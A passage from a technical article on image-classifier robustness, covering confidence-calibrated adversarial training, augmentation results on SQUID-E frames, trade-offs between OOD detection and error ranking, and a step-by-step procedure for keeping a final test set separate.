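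Stutz and colleagues argue that this goal causes two problems. First, the network must be confident in the right class for changes up to the limit ε, but its behavior beyond that is unconstrained, so attackers can often succeed with a slightly larger change. Second, if an image of another class lies within the limit, the network must be confident in both classes at the same point. They prove that in a simple case with two such images, an adversarially trained network must misclassify one of them, even though a perfect classifier exists.

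Their method lowers the network's confidence on attacked images, so that the system can reject them. The attack used in training looks for the change that gives any wrong class the highest confidence. The label for the altered image is then

λ · (the correct label) + (1 − λ) · (equal probabilities), where λ = (1 − max|δᵢ| / ε)^ρ.

With ρ = 10 and three classes, an altered picture of a bird gets a label of 0.57 for "bird" if the largest change is a tenth of the limit. At half the limit, the label is already almost one third for each class. The network tends to keep its confidence low beyond the limit too, because equal probabilities are an easier pattern to extend than high confidence in one class.

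Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that the system rejects at most 1% of the clean images it would otherwise classify correctly. They report that after training on one type of pixel attack, the network also resisted larger changes, other types of pixel attack and attacks that alter only a frame around the image. It was more accurate on clean images than a network trained with adversarial training. Their attacks aimed for high confidence, which is the right way to test a defence that relies on low confidence.

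The resistance depends on abstaining, though, so an attacker who only wants to stop the system from answering could still succeed. A system that abstains on attacked images may also abstain on images with harmless blur or noise, so a tester should measure its coverage on those images.

The remedies for other failures offer little protection against adversarial attacks. Peterson and colleagues found that soft labels raised average accuracy under a one-step attack from about 21% to 25%, but under a stronger attack with many steps, accuracy was 1% with soft labels and 0% with single labels. ACET lowered the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on attacked images from 1.000 to 0.633, but the AUROC for telling them from clean images was still only 0.512.

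### Training for hard clear images

Training on the hard photographs themselves failed for ImageNet-A. Developers more often alter ordinary training images. AugMix applies several random chains of simple changes to an image and blends the results. PixMix blends training images with fractals and other intricate patterns, and mixup blends training images with each other.

Sanders and colleagues tested AugMix and several simpler alterations. The middle column of results covers frames that people rated at least 80% certain, which are the closest to images that are hard but clear.

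| Training images | All SQUID-E frames | Frames clear to people | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 61% | 75% | 93% |
| The same, with AugMix | 60% | 77% | 93% |
| The same, with noise and masking | 64% | 81% | 91% |
| The same, with colour, shape, noise and masking changes | 64% | 80% | 87% |
| SQUID-E frames | 70% | 81% | 71% |

On the clear frames, adding noise and hiding parts of ordinary photographs worked as well as training on real video frames, and it lowered the score on ordinary photographs by only 2 points. AugMix's 2-point gain is smaller than the variation between training runs. These results cover one type of network and four kinds of event, and they do not include PixMix or mixup. Test images damaged with PixMix, such as those Wang and Nalisnick used, are also unsuitable for testing a network trained with PixMix, because the network has already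 been trained on that kind of damage.

Pretraining on more images has been the most effective way to improve accuracy on ImageNet-A. It raised a ResNet-50's accuracy by about 9 points, while training with painting textures raised it by 0.13 points. The largest gains, such as Perception Encoder's, also involve bigger networks and different designs. A developer who can't afford such training can start from a published pretrained model.

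### Does better OOD detection worsen the ranking of ordinary errors?

Training on sample outliers to handle unfamiliar objects, such as teapots, could in principle make a system worse at detecting its own mistakes on familiar ones, such as birds. Suppose the outliers include many pictures of empty reeds. The network may learn to give lower confidence to any image with reeds in it, and its confidence in the heron may fall from 0.8 to 0.5. If it also calls a bicycle a boat with confidence 0.6, the correct answer now ranks below the wrong one in confidence.

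Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier analysed 22 rejection scores and showed that different scores suit the two goals. They cite a similar pattern in medical imaging, where one benchmark found that no score beat softmax confidence on every source of failure, and another found that feature-based scores did better on OOD images.

The effect of training is less settled. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared three training methods, but none uses sample outliers, so their results can't show whether outlier exposure worsens the ranking of errors. A change in training can worsen that ranking. Li and colleagues' CutMix network was better than an ordinary network at rejecting handwritten digits but had a worse AURC on familiar images.

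Remedies can also interfere with OOD detection. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe an experiment by Krumpl and colleagues, who tested 21 rejection scores on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. Networks with adversarial training had a lower average AUROC for OOD images than the network trained with the original recipe. The average was also slightly lower for recipes that raised accuracy with strong regularisation, such as mixup and CutMix. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also cite work in which training networks to cluster each class's features more tightly improved OOD detection but made the networks worse at handling shifted images.

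### A procedure that keeps the final test separate

1. Divide the stress-test images into three parts before anyone studies the failures: one for training, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. Divide them by source, not image by image. All six frames from a SQUID-E video should go into the same part, and so should duplicates and altered versions of one photograph.
2. Give the final part to someone who will not train the classifier. Include images that the remedy did not prepare it for, such as out-of-class images from a new collection, ambiguous images from another generator and a different type of attack.
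3. Run the current classifier on the training part and sort its failures by kind. Choose a remedy for the most costly kind, and check people's labels first, because some failures will be errors in the test.
4. Train a control network on the same images without the remedy. For soft labels, the control uses single labels. For outlier exposure, it uses only the valid images. Train both networks several times to see how much results vary by chance.
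5. Choose λ, the abstention threshold and other settings on the second part. If it has no outliers, make some from valid images. Hendrycks and colleagues did this by averaging two pictures, shuffling a picture's tiles, inverting its colours and adding noise.
6. Fix every setting and run the final test once. Report accuracy and AURC on ordinary images, log loss against people's labels on ambiguous ones, and acceptance rates for near and far out-of-class images separately. For attacks, give the attacker full knowledge of the rejection rule.
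7. If the results lead to another round of training, move the final images into the training part and collect new ones. A developer who keeps adjusting a classifier to the same final images is using them as training data, even if the network never sees them.
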